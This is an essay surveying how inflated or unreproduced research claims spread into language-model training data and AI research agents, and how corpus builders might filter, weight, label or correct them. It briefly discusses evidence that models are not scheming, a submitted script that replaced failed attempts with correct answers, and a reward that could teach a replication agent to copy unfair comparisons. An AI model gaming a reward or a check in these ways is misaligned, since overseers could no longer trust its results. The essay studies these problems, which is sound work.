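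Models also overstate how much earlier research has settled, which could lead an agent to skip a test. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked six frontier systems whether anyone had studied them. The systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered a question fully or almost fully, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. If an agent asks whether anyone has compared an optimizer with a well-tuned baseline, a model might therefore wrongly answer that someone has, or almost has, even though it could have caught the error by checking the earlier paper.

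### Agents that run the experiments

An agent that runs its own experiments has evidence from outside the literature. The largest test so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted on alphaXiv on 19 November 2026 (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*). In the test, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on language models small enough for others to rerun.

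Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own work before publishing it, often within hours. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Training on a literature of mostly positive results evidently doesn't stop agents from reporting failures when they have run the experiment and the rules reward honesty.

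Checks that involved the code worked much better than checks of the text. An agent editing a journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each, such as a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent checked its own paper, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked, and withdrew the paper. With the leak fixed, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significant.

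Agents that read only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so an objection was almost no evidence that a draft was broken. When an editor turned 156 major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion.

The agents were worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. A corpus full of such papers would have the opposite fault from today's literature, because it would teach models that methods fail even though the experiments were too small to show whether they work.

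Maier also reports that the agents' papers scored about two points higher out of ten than 202 human preprints for rigour and for matching claims to evidence. But two Gemini models gave those scores from the text alone, and all 21 text-only judges in the study failed a simple check with scrambled text. The overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication.

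In continual learning, 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of papers at leading conferences. The agents may be less inventive, but the human figure is a reported success rate and may be inflated. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This is more worrying for the choice of methods, because a single inflated result could draw in many agents.

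### Agents' papers as training data

Fabricated and misreported results in agents' papers can reach other agents long before they enter a training corpus. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a preprint server where agents upload their papers and search each other's.

Warnings about the training route often cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who trained generative models on the output of earlier models over several generations. Rare kinds of data disappeared from the output, an effect known as model collapse. *Dead Science Walking* compares the lost data to null results and failed replications. Critics, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues, pointed out that collapse depends on replacing the original data. When they kept that data and added each new generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

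Builders of scientific corpora generally keep old papers, so the critics' scenario is closer to what will happen. But this debate is about whether models keep the variety and quality of their original data, not whether the claims in that data are true. A corpus that keeps every human-written paper can still accumulate copies of a false claim.

A simple model shows how slow correction could be. Suppose the first paper on a method makes a false claim. Each later paper either runs a fair test and reports the truth, or repeats the conclusion of a randomly chosen earlier paper. If a fraction *e* of new papers run tests, the expected share of papers making the false claim falls roughly as *n*^(−*e*), where *n* is the total number of papers. If half of new papers run tests, the share halves each time the total quadruples. If one in ten runs a test, the total must grow about a thousandfold for the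 share to halve.

Correction would be much faster if agents gave fair tests more weight than repetitions. There is little sign yet of long chains of repetition. Maier reports that citation chains among the 936 agents' studies were no deeper than in a random baseline.

### Why safety research is more exposed

An agent that believes an inflated claim about an optimizer can check it by training a network. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, often lacks this check. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm just to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system.

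Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers on these tasks leaves in place the errors that reviewers tend to miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes, but in alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The agent that adopted method A untested could have run a $10,000 test, but no such test is available here. Overstating every safety method by the same amount could therefore still be harmful.

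Errors that agents share make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being wrong after all ten results. If the papers provide no evidence about scheming when that assumption is wrong, the risk is about 2%, roughly eighty times higher, even though none of the papers has a mistake in its experiments.

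Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more correlated than human researchers' errors, because copies of a model have the same weights, training data and training process. They don't measure the correlation, and human researchers share assumptions too. The argument also applies less to safety work with clear outcomes, such as testing whether a monitor catches planted attacks.

Some evidence from other research supports the concern. Many of the 936 agents ran on the same model families, and Maier reports that they had the same blind spots. Torres describes a protein design team that had one agent review the others' work. This helped, but some errors could still get through because the agents shared assumptions. In an illustrative simulation by Bao and colleagues, AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike, and knowledge peaks at an intermediate level of AI use.

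Using different models as reviewers might reduce the overlap. Torres mentions MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that draws its review panels from different model families where possible. But models from different companies probably learn about methods from many of the same papers, so a mixed panel could still share any errors in those papers.

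## Filtering, weighting and labelling the training corpus

A review panel of models from several companies can't catch an error that all the models learned from the same papers. The people who assemble the training corpus could act earlier by removing a doubtful paper, giving it less weight, labelling it, or adding evidence that contradicts it. Some of these options take much more work than others, and some would not teach a model that a method fails.

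### Removing papers

The Retraction Watch database already lists retracted papers. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 of them in peS2o, the collection that supplied Dolma's academic papers, and estimated that about 12,200 were there. For 79% of those, peS2o contained no mention of the retraction. Deleting all 12,200 would shrink peS2o by about 0.03%.

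Removing retracted papers would also do very little about overclaimed machine learning results. Nearly three-quarters of the retracted papers were in health and biology, and the retraction notices mostly cite problems such as unreliable data, paper mills and manipulated images. A journal would probably not retract the paper on the imaginary optimizer over a baseline that was run only once.

A builder could go further and remove every paper whose result an agent failed to reproduce. In the earlier worked example, 40 of 100 claims were true and 81 reproduction attempts failed. Removing those 81 papers would leave 19, of which 16 would be right. The remaining literature would be much more accurate, but it would lack 24 of the 40 methods that work. The example also assumed that false claims rarely reproduce, which often isn't true.

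A paper's claim stays in the corpus after the paper is deleted, because other documents repeat it. In a random sample of retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. If a filter removes an optimizer paper but keeps a blog post about it, the training data still includes the claimed two-point gain but no longer includes the appendix, which lists forty settings.

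Models do not always learn the errors in their training corpus. Gracia compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that included uncorrected EU laws, with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the errors, it should have preferred the uncorrected wording more often than the general model did. It preferred that wording in 53.0% of passages, compared with 54.6% for the general model. This is weak evidence because both models were small and of an older type, but it is a reason to test what a model has learned as well as count the bad documents in its corpus.

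Developers can also try to remove a claim after training. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained models to forget the answers to the first set, and then tested them on the second. With claims from computer science papers, one method cut a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on the first set from 94% to 58%, but its score on the second set fell only from 89% to 88%. The method had mostly suppressed answers to particular questions and left the claims in the model.

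A different method was better at removing claims from retracted papers. It cut a Llama model's scores on both sets, from 85% to 33% and from 76% to 13%. But the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 51%, and it also lost answers about related papers that were not targeted for removal. For now, keeping a claim out of the training data looks easier than removing it from a trained model.

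### Weighting papers

Instead of choosing between keeping and deleting, a builder can give each document *d* a weight *w* that controls how much the model learns from it. Ordinary pretraining looks for the parameters θ that maximise the total log-probability of the documents. The weighted version maximises

Σ *w*(*d*) × log *p*(*d*; θ), summed over all documents.

Training is ordinary if every document has a weight of 1, and a document with a weight of 0 is removed. A weight of 0.30 makes each update from a document 30% as large, which on average has about the same effect as including it in three passes out of ten. Multiplying by the weights takes almost no compute, so the work is in finding them.

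Suppose a corpus contains ten papers on ten similar methods, eight reporting a gain and two reporting none. Agents fail to reproduce the eight positive results and succeed with the two negative ones. The builder uses the probabilities from the earlier example on failed attempts as weights, 0.30 for a claim after a failure and 0.84 after a success. The positive papers then have a total weight of 8 × 0.30 = 2.4, and the negative ones 2 × 0.84 = 1.68. If the abstracts look alike up to the result, the model's best estimate that the next one reports a gain is 2.4/4.08, or 59%:

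| Treatment | Total weight of positive papers | Total weight of negative papers | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Weights of 0.30 and 0.84 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 59% |
| Removing papers below 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Weighting lowers the figure from 80% to 59%, which is an improvement but still far too high. Each of the eight positive claims has a 30% chance of being true. Each of the two negative claims has an 84% chance of being true, which leaves a 16% chance that its method works. The expected number of working methods is therefore 8 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.16 = 2.72 out of ten, or 27%. Removal gives a figure below this.

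Giving a claim a low weight reduces what the model learns from it but doesn't provide evidence against it. If all ten papers had been positive and each had a weight of 0.30, the positive share would still be 100%. This is a serious limitation in machine learning because abstracts almost never report a failure, and weighting can't supply the missing reports.

Corpus builders already weight documents, though for other purposes. *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of models, describes classifiers that rate documents for educational content and difficulty. The team gained most by giving more weight to highly educational material at high-school and undergraduate level. *RefinedGAW* (2026) ranks German academic web pages by a score with seven components, including educational value, signs of reasoning, information density and freedom from advertising. A polished paper with an untuned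 baseline could score well on all seven.

### The sound parts of a doubtful paper

A paper that claims a two-point gain from a new optimizer may also derive the update rule correctly, explain why momentum helps, describe the benchmark and include working code. This material is useful for training a model, and it remains correct even if the gain doesn't replicate.

A weight on a whole paper applies to every token in it. Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens, and 300 of them state or repeat a doubtful gain. At a weight of 0.30, the model loses 70% of what it would have learned from the paper, which is equivalent to removing 7,000 tokens, 6,790 of which had nothing wrong with them. Applying the weight only to the 300 tokens would reduce the loss to the equivalent of 210 tokens.

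Labelling an overclaimed result lets the whole paper keep its full weight in training. A short note beside the claim can record that an independent test with a tuned baseline found no gain. The derivation and code have no note. Each result in a paper can have its own label, which helps when a method works on small models but fails on large ones.

The first step, finding the claims in each paper, looks manageable. Paul and colleagues had GPT-5 extract between one and five claims from each paper, and three other models rated the extracted claims. In computer science, 95% of the claims got a high score for accuracy from at least two of the three models, and expert ratings of a small sample mostly agreed with the models' ratings. Deciding whether an extracted claim is true is much harder. The builder would also need to label the claim wherever it recurs, including in other people's papers and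 on web pages.

### Labels that speed up training

Most experiments with labels come from research on metadata conditioning, which aims to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested one of the simplest labels, the domain name of a document's source website. During the first 90% of training, every document began with a line giving its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model read this line but was not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training used unlabelled documents. The method is called MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

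A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they also saw gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on two other corpora.

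The unlabelled stage at the end was important. A model trained with labels throughout did much worse when tested without them, scoring 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model. An engineer's question about optimizers won't come with a reliability label, so a corpus with such labels would probably need a similar final stage.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the domain names with meaningless codes. They concluded from this and a test with topic labels that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source, so a label doesn't have to indicate that an encyclopedia is more careful than a forum. Labels can also steer a trained model. On a commonsense test, a MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

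*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a formula that explains why a label changes the model's task. If documents come from several sources *f*, an ordinary model's prediction is

*p*(next token | text) = Σ *p*(next token | text, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text), summed over the sources.

Without a label, a model can only infer where a text came from using the text itself. For sound and overclaimed papers, that inference may be little better than chance, because several of the usual faults don't show in the text.

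### Quality scores

A reliability label would be more like a quality score than a web address, and the evidence on quality scores changed within a year. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, each scored for educational value, nominally from 0 to 5. A model trained with the full web address before each page matched the ordinary model after only 60 billion tokens. Putting the score there instead gave no speed-up.

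In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same scores before rounding. The collection had already dropped pages scoring below 3, so the rounded scores took only three values, while the unrounded ones distinguished tenths of a point. The unrounded scores also matched the ordinary model with 60 billion tokens. Here are the average scores on nine tests when the prompt included five worked examples:

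| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Web address | 47.7% |
| Educational score, rounded | 46.6% |
| Educational score, unrounded | 47.3% |
| Web address and rounded score | 46.1% |

The differences are about one percentage point or less. The figures for the two helpful labels are averages over three runs. In the first study, the benefit of web addresses also disappeared when the prompts contained no worked examples. The team could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because their data and test suite were different. Adding the rounded score to the web address cancelled the gain from the address, and adding the unrounded score brought no lasting benefit.

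A builder should label claims with probabilities such as 0.30 and 0.84, instead of "reproduced" and "not reproduced", if fine detail is what makes a score useful. These studies can't settle that for truth labels, because their scores measured how educational a page was. A language model rated sample pages, and a simple program learned to imitate its ratings. The tests measured the trained model's general knowledge and how fast it acquired that knowledge. A clear tutorial on the imaginary optimizer could have earned a high score, and the tests would not have shown that the optimizer doesn't work.

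Developers of large models use metadata. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun on a 196-billion-parameter model, describes labels for content type, language, domain and source, but mentions none for reliability.

### Where to put a reliability label

A label helps training when it makes the text that follows easier to predict. Wikipedia's web address does this because Wikipedia has its own style, but a reliability label might not. Suppose 100 abstracts all report a gain, and the corpus builder puts "held up" before 40 of them and "did not hold up" before the other 60. Because a reported gain follows both labels, the labels don't help the model predict the text. The model might even learn to expect a reported gain after "did not hold up".

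Placing the reliability label after the text, and requiring the model to predict it, would train the model to estimate how likely a paper is to hold up, which ordinary pretraining does not do. If 60% of the papers did not hold up, the model's best starting estimate for that label is 60%, and any clue in the abstract that improves the estimate reduces its loss. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tried this with rounded educational scores. The scores were useless before the text but helped when the model had to predict them afterwards, matching the ordinary model with 80 billion tokens. It is unknown whether this would work for reliability.

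### Claims marked as false

Some researchers have trained models on claims explicitly marked as false. In the work by Slocum and colleagues described earlier, warnings at the top of false documents did little to stop models from believing the plausible claims. A more conspicuous warning, that the text was a fake document from "Makebelievistan", made no difference. Warnings also failed in training conversations, whether in the user's question or the assistant's answer. In both formats they weakened belief only in the most outlandish claims.

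Telling a model to pretend that the claim was true worked better, but it prevented belief completely only in conversations and helped less in ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads a model to learn the claim as part of a role, without changing its usual answers. Papers are ordinary documents, so the most effective form of this method, which relies on conversations, suits them poorly.

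This suggests that adding "not reproduced" to a million papers may not be enough on its own, but it doesn't show that labels can't work. Slocum and colleagues trained on thousands of documents that all argued for the same claim, so a label would have had far more to counteract than it would with one overclaimed paper. Their training data also apparently gave the model no practice in using the warning. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model learned less from a source with an unreliable tag after seeing questions whose answers contradicted that source.

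A builder could therefore start by training the model on a set of claims that each come with the paper, the label, the results of the fair test, and some questions and answers that depend on those results. If the model learned from this set what the label means, it might apply that meaning to labelled claims that have no further evidence. This is a guess based on small experiments with artificial tags.

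Labels are much more effective in a prompt than in pretraining. For each of 59 official corrections to EU law, Gracia showed five models the original passage and the correction and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53% of the time, and the larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the correction in 99–100% of cases and the smallest in 65%. The test was easy because the labels almost stated the answer, but it suggests that labels could help a research agent that looks papers up, even if they do little in pretraining.

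A label that is always right creates a different problem, because a model can learn to follow the label regardless of the content. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions where a tag reading "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect. Telling two of the models to ignore the tag didn't help.

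The models answered most of these questions correctly without a tag, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The damage was easier to see on mathematics questions, where models trained with perfectly reliable tags got 32–41% right once the tags were removed, compared with 81–87% for models whose tags had been right half the time. The models trained with reliable tags had apparently learned to read the tag instead of solving the problem.

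Reliability labels on papers could have the same effect. A model might learn to rely on the label instead of judging whether the baseline was tuned, a skill it needs for new papers that nobody has checked. Models depended more on the tag when it had been more reliable in training. On one set of science questions, they followed a misplaced tag 95% of the time after training with perfect tags, but only 5% of the time when the training tags had been right half the time. The reliability of labels from real reproductions would be somewhere between these two levels. Leaving most claims unlabelled may not prevent the problem. When Jia and Wu tagged only 1–10% of the training questions, misplaced tags still lowered the models' accuracy, and they lowered it more as the tagged share grew.

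### Adding the missing evidence

Weighting the documents in a corpus can't add negative evidence that the corpus lacks, so someone has to write or collect it. *Dead Science Walking* proposes machine-readable databases of null results, both for training models and for reference. Each record would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size with a confidence interval, a link to any registered plan, and the origin of the data. A useful record of an optimizer comparison would also need the tuning budget for each method and the number of runs. The paper reports no training experiment.

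Many null results don't exist as text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results. Machine learning has some material ready to collect, including the logbooks from the ICML challenge, tables from benchmarks that tune every optimizer equally, and Ritzert's leaderboard of graph learning results. A builder could turn that leaderboard into short documents giving the best known score for each standard method, which would correct stale baselines without rerunning anything. At SAI's estimate of $8,900 for a typical oral paper, checking a thousand papers by rerunning their experiments would cost about $9 million.

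In the ten-paper example, adding 20 negative papers would reduce the positive share to 8 out of 30, or 27%, which is the expected share of methods that work. If the weights were also applied, adding six would be enough. But a builder can aim for 27% only if they already know that figure, and adding papers to reach it does not replace testing the methods.

Reports on unpublished ideas teach a model how often ideas fail, but it needs new tests of published claims to learn how often those claims fail. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas and publish the 100 that seem to work, of which 40 do. If they then release honest reports on the other 900, only 10% of the literature is positive. A model that treats all the reports alike might give any method a 10% chance of working, even though a published claim has a 40% chance of being true.

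One record per method may also be too few to change a model's belief. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models typically needed thousands of documents to believe a false claim. A builder could do as those researchers did and have a language model write thousands of varied documents about each failed reproduction. But in the earlier example, a failed attempt by a weak agent lowers the probability of a claim only from 40% to 30%, so thousands of documents stating flatly that the method doesn't work would overstate the evidence against it.

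Retraction notices are easier to add, since they are short and public. Gracia proposes a metadata field that links each document to any retraction notice or correction, so that builders can drop, replace or flag the text. A notice is most useful next to the paper it concerns, because the models that missed most of the retractions in Thelwall's study may have been trained on the notices without learning to link them to the papers.

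*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a card for each scientific AI system, stating its sources, its treatment of retracted papers, whether machine-written reports can re-enter the corpus, and the share of empirical claims with a negative or null outcome. The example card lists this share as 8%. Reporting it would at least reveal when a corpus contains almost no failures. The paper's proposed score for citing retracted work is easier to game. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that are retracted and carry no warning, so a system that cites nothing gets a perfect score.

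### Where the labels would come from

Labels based on the type of source take the least work to produce. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system for health questions that multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability weight, set by hand at 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. If the paper on the imaginary optimizer had a relevance of 0.80 and a blog post refuting it had 0.90, the paper would score 0.76 and the post 0.45. The weights may be reasonable for medicine, but they can't separate good optimizer papers from bad ones that have also passed peer review.

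Another option is to have a language model judge the text. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) comes close to scoring documents for truth, since it rates educational text for factual accuracy as well as teaching quality. A large model compares documents in pairs, and a smaller one learns to reproduce its judgments. This should work for well-known facts but less well for claims about a new optimizer, because the judge's training data on that optimizer is mostly the inventors' paper.

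Automated checks of code and results use better evidence but also make mistakes. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* found mistakes in nearly every paper, so removing every flagged paper would leave almost nothing. Even matching titles, which is much easier than deciding whether a baseline was properly tuned, can go wrong. Gracia matched retracted papers by title and year, and the first check confirmed only 25 of 30 matches, below the standard set in advance, though a larger check confirmed 145 of 150. When an AI model read papers that cited retracted work, a second check confirmed only 24 of 32 citations, partly because publishers' sites blocked access.

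Suppose 40 of 100 claims are true, and a checker flags 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. It flags 36 false claims and 8 true ones. Removing them leaves 56 claims, of which 32 are true, so the share of true claims rises from 40% to 57%, a useful gain from a mediocre checker. But if every paper reported success, the remaining ones do too, so the filtered corpus still makes research look more successful than it is.

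Checking papers against their code can also penalize authors for releasing it, since an auditor can't find a mismatch without the code. In the audit by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, the accepted papers at Agents4Science looked better partly because the agent couldn't check most of their claims. If a builder lowers the weight of papers that fail a check but leaves unchecked papers at full weight, authors can avoid the risk of a lower weight by releasing nothing.

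In the earlier example, 19 of 100 checked claims get a weight of 0.84 and 81 get 0.30. The average is 0.40, the same as the share of claims that were true before anyone checked. This suggests that unchecked papers should start at 0.40 rather than 1, which would be fairer to authors who release code. Their papers would then lose no weight on average, and those with sound results would gain some. A builder could set a lower starting weight for papers without code if those papers turned out to be less reliable. If checkers can test only certain kinds of claim, the average has to come from claims of the same kind.

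Authors may also start writing to pass the filter if being in a training corpus affects whether models recommend their methods. In the test by James and colleagues, softer wording alone sharply lowered a claim's overstatement score. A filter based on such scores would encourage more modest abstracts, which would be an improvement, but the unfair baseline would remain. Authors could just as easily claim falsely that they tuned every method equally, though they would find it harder to fake a result that somebody else has to reproduce.

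If models learn to trust a label in the text saying that a result held up, authors might write that label into their own papers. The model in *Steerable by Design* receives its labels through a separate input that can't be changed by ordinary text, which would prevent this. The corpus builder would still have to keep authors' claims about reproduction out of that input.

### The missing experiment

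No published experiment appears to have trained a model on machine learning papers weighted or labelled by whether their claims held up, and then tested how well the model judges methods. ByteDance's filter graded papers, including machine learning papers, on their text alone. The other studies altered web pages, made-up facts or quiz questions.

The design of *MAPLE* (2026) would suit the experiment. It trains matched models of 500 million parameters on the same news articles, with and without labels for web address, country and continent, and varies labels in training and labels at question time separately. A version for research claims could start every run from the same set of papers and change only their treatment. One model would train on the unaltered set, and others would train on versions with papers removed, weights applied, labels attached or new tests added.

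The questions should cover both methods whose re-tests were in the training data and methods whose re-tests were not in any of it. If a model improved only on the first group, it would have memorised some corrections. Improvement on the second group would mean it had learned something about which claims to doubt. A small model may have learned too little about optimizers to show any difference, so a null result at 500 million parameters wouldn't rule out an effect in a larger model.

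## Training models on the outcomes of experiments

A developer can also leave the corpus as it is and correct the model afterwards by training it on the outcomes of experiments. The developer can have the model predict whether a method works, with a reward of 1 minus the squared gap between its stated probability and the measured outcome. A model that gives a failed optimizer a 90% chance of working receives 0.19, while one that gives it 40% receives 0.84. The developer can also have an agent run experiments and reward it for the results.

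Both kinds of reward depend on what happened in an experiment, unlike the reward model that Bao and colleagues built from scientists' opinions. But the developer still has to decide what counts as an outcome, and the easiest outcomes to collect are the numbers in published papers.

### Outcomes from published tables

Wen, Si and colleagues found that models not trained for the task couldn't tell which of two research ideas had scored higher, and they also trained a model to do it. They used a language model to extract ideas and results from conference papers, and paired only ideas compared in the same paper. The right answer was whichever idea won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises older papers. On 1,585 pairs that included newer ideas, the model picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 52% before fine-tuning.

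Some of that improvement may come from more consistent answers. Wen, Si and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and marked the answer wrong if the model didn't pick the same one both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, so the untrained GPT-4.1 may have had some skill that its inconsistent answers hid.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing also judged 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but this overstates their accuracy because the same 45 pairs determined who was best.

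The most relevant test used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines. Language models wrote about half of the ideas, and researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system picked the winner 21 times (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill. A predictor that always chose the baseline would also do well if most of the new ideas failed.

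### How a predictor inherits inflated results

Apart from those 33 comparisons, every outcome came from a paper's own results. Student annotators checked the test pairs and removed some openly unfair comparisons, but they could judge only from the papers' text. Wen, Si and colleagues ruled out some crude shortcuts. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea made little difference. But these checks also relied on the published winner being the real one.

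Suppose a new method has a true chance *q* of beating a well-tuned baseline. If papers report every real win, and also report a win in a share *e* of the cases where the method should have lost, the probability of a reported win is *q* + (1 − *q*)*e*. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 optimizers worked and 90 abstracts reported a gain, so *e* is 50/60, or about 0.83. The probability of a reported win is then 90% for a method with a 40% true chance of winning, and still 83% for a method with none. A model trained on these reports to predict the winner would pick the new method every time.

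If *e* is the same for every method, a model that states probabilities will still rank the methods correctly, and the developer could estimate *e* from a few dozen fair tests and convert the probabilities back. But *e* may be higher for fashionable methods, in which case rescaling can't correct errors in the ranking. If *e* is 0.95 for a fashionable method with a 20% chance of working, its probability of a reported win is 96%, which puts it ahead of a better method whose probability of a reported win is 90%.

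If a model were trained on logs of coding agents' reproduction attempts to predict whether an attempt succeeds, the success rate it learned would depend on the agents as well as the claims. The model would also learn to expect success for false claims that are easy to reproduce, such as the one about the imaginary optimizer. To learn which methods work, a model needs outcomes from fair comparisons.

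### Learning to weigh evidence in biology

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained models on measurements instead of papers' conclusions. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, covers how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each question contains a hypothesis (for example, that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene) and up to 16 results from other experiments. The model outputs a probability that the hypothesis is true, and the right answer comes from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

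Half of the hypotheses are true, so always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that, although their discrimination was about 0.75. Their stated probabilities were generally too low. This may be partly because Igoe and colleagues imposed an even split on naturally unbalanced data. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

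Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The best version, a classifier that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, had a Brier score of 0.177 and a discrimination of 0.82. They trained two other versions, which wrote their probabilities as text, with a squared-gap reward like the one above. These versions were better calibrated than the classifier but worse at ranking.

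Every model overreacted to new results. Suppose one result leads a model to multiply the odds of a hypothesis by ten, raising its probability from 50% to 91%. The slopes that Igoe and colleagues measured imply these justified probabilities:

| Model | Slope | Probability after the update | Probability the outcomes justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.13 | 91% | 57% |
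| Trained classifier | 0.41 | 91% | 72% |
| Trained to write a probability, without reasoning | 0.89 | 91% | 89% |

These slopes measure how outcomes vary with the model's updates, so they avoid the flaw in the Kaggle study's slopes. The classifier had the best overall score but still updated much too far on each new result. A research agent that did the same could rely too heavily on the first paper it read about an optimizer.

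### What carries over to a new field

When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of its performance, depending on the field. Its calibration carried over to the new field, but its discrimination did not. They suggest that calibration may have carried over because of the even split between true and false hypotheses, since a model that has learned only that half of all hypotheses are true will be calibrated in any field where that is so.

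Machine learning has no such even split. Suppose a model learns from claims about optimizers, 40% of which hold up, and then judges claims about graph networks, 20% of which do. If it answers 0.4 every time, its Brier score will be worse by (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 than if it answered 0.2. About a hundred fair tests of graph networks would give the survival rate to within roughly eight percentage points, which is enough to remove most of that error. But knowing the rate wouldn't let the model tell which graph network claims hold up. It would probably need outcomes for many individual graph network methods to do that.

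Discrimination may carry over better between closely related areas. In Wang and colleagues' study, results from four pretraining setups improved Claude Opus 5's ranking of changes in a fifth. Those setups have far more in common than drug screens and population genetics do. However, in one setup, Marin, results from the other setups improved the overall ranking but made Opus 5 slightly worse at choosing the few most promising changes.

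### Rewarding an agent for matching a paper

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to run experiments from papers. They built a collection of 310 tasks, Replica, by removing one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers. For each task, the agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate the missing figure by rerunning the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and delegates the programming to a coding agent running GPT-5.5.

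A judge, also built on GPT-5.5, examines each attempt alongside the original figure and scores it on resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The average of the five scores is the reward. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time on 68 tasks from fields it had not trained on.

The reward is only as accurate as the judge. On ten tasks where this judge and a simpler one disagreed, the rank correlation between this judge's ordering of the attempts and a human expert's was 0.19. The correlation between experts was also low, at 0.30.

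Suppose the paper on the imaginary optimizer were one of the tasks. One attempt copies the unequal tuning and finds the two-point gain, which could earn full marks on all five scores. Another gives the baseline the same forty tries and finds almost no gain. This second attempt differs from the paper in figure, claim and method, so it might get half marks on those three scores and an average of 0.7. Reinforcement learning would then make the agent more likely to copy the unfair comparison.

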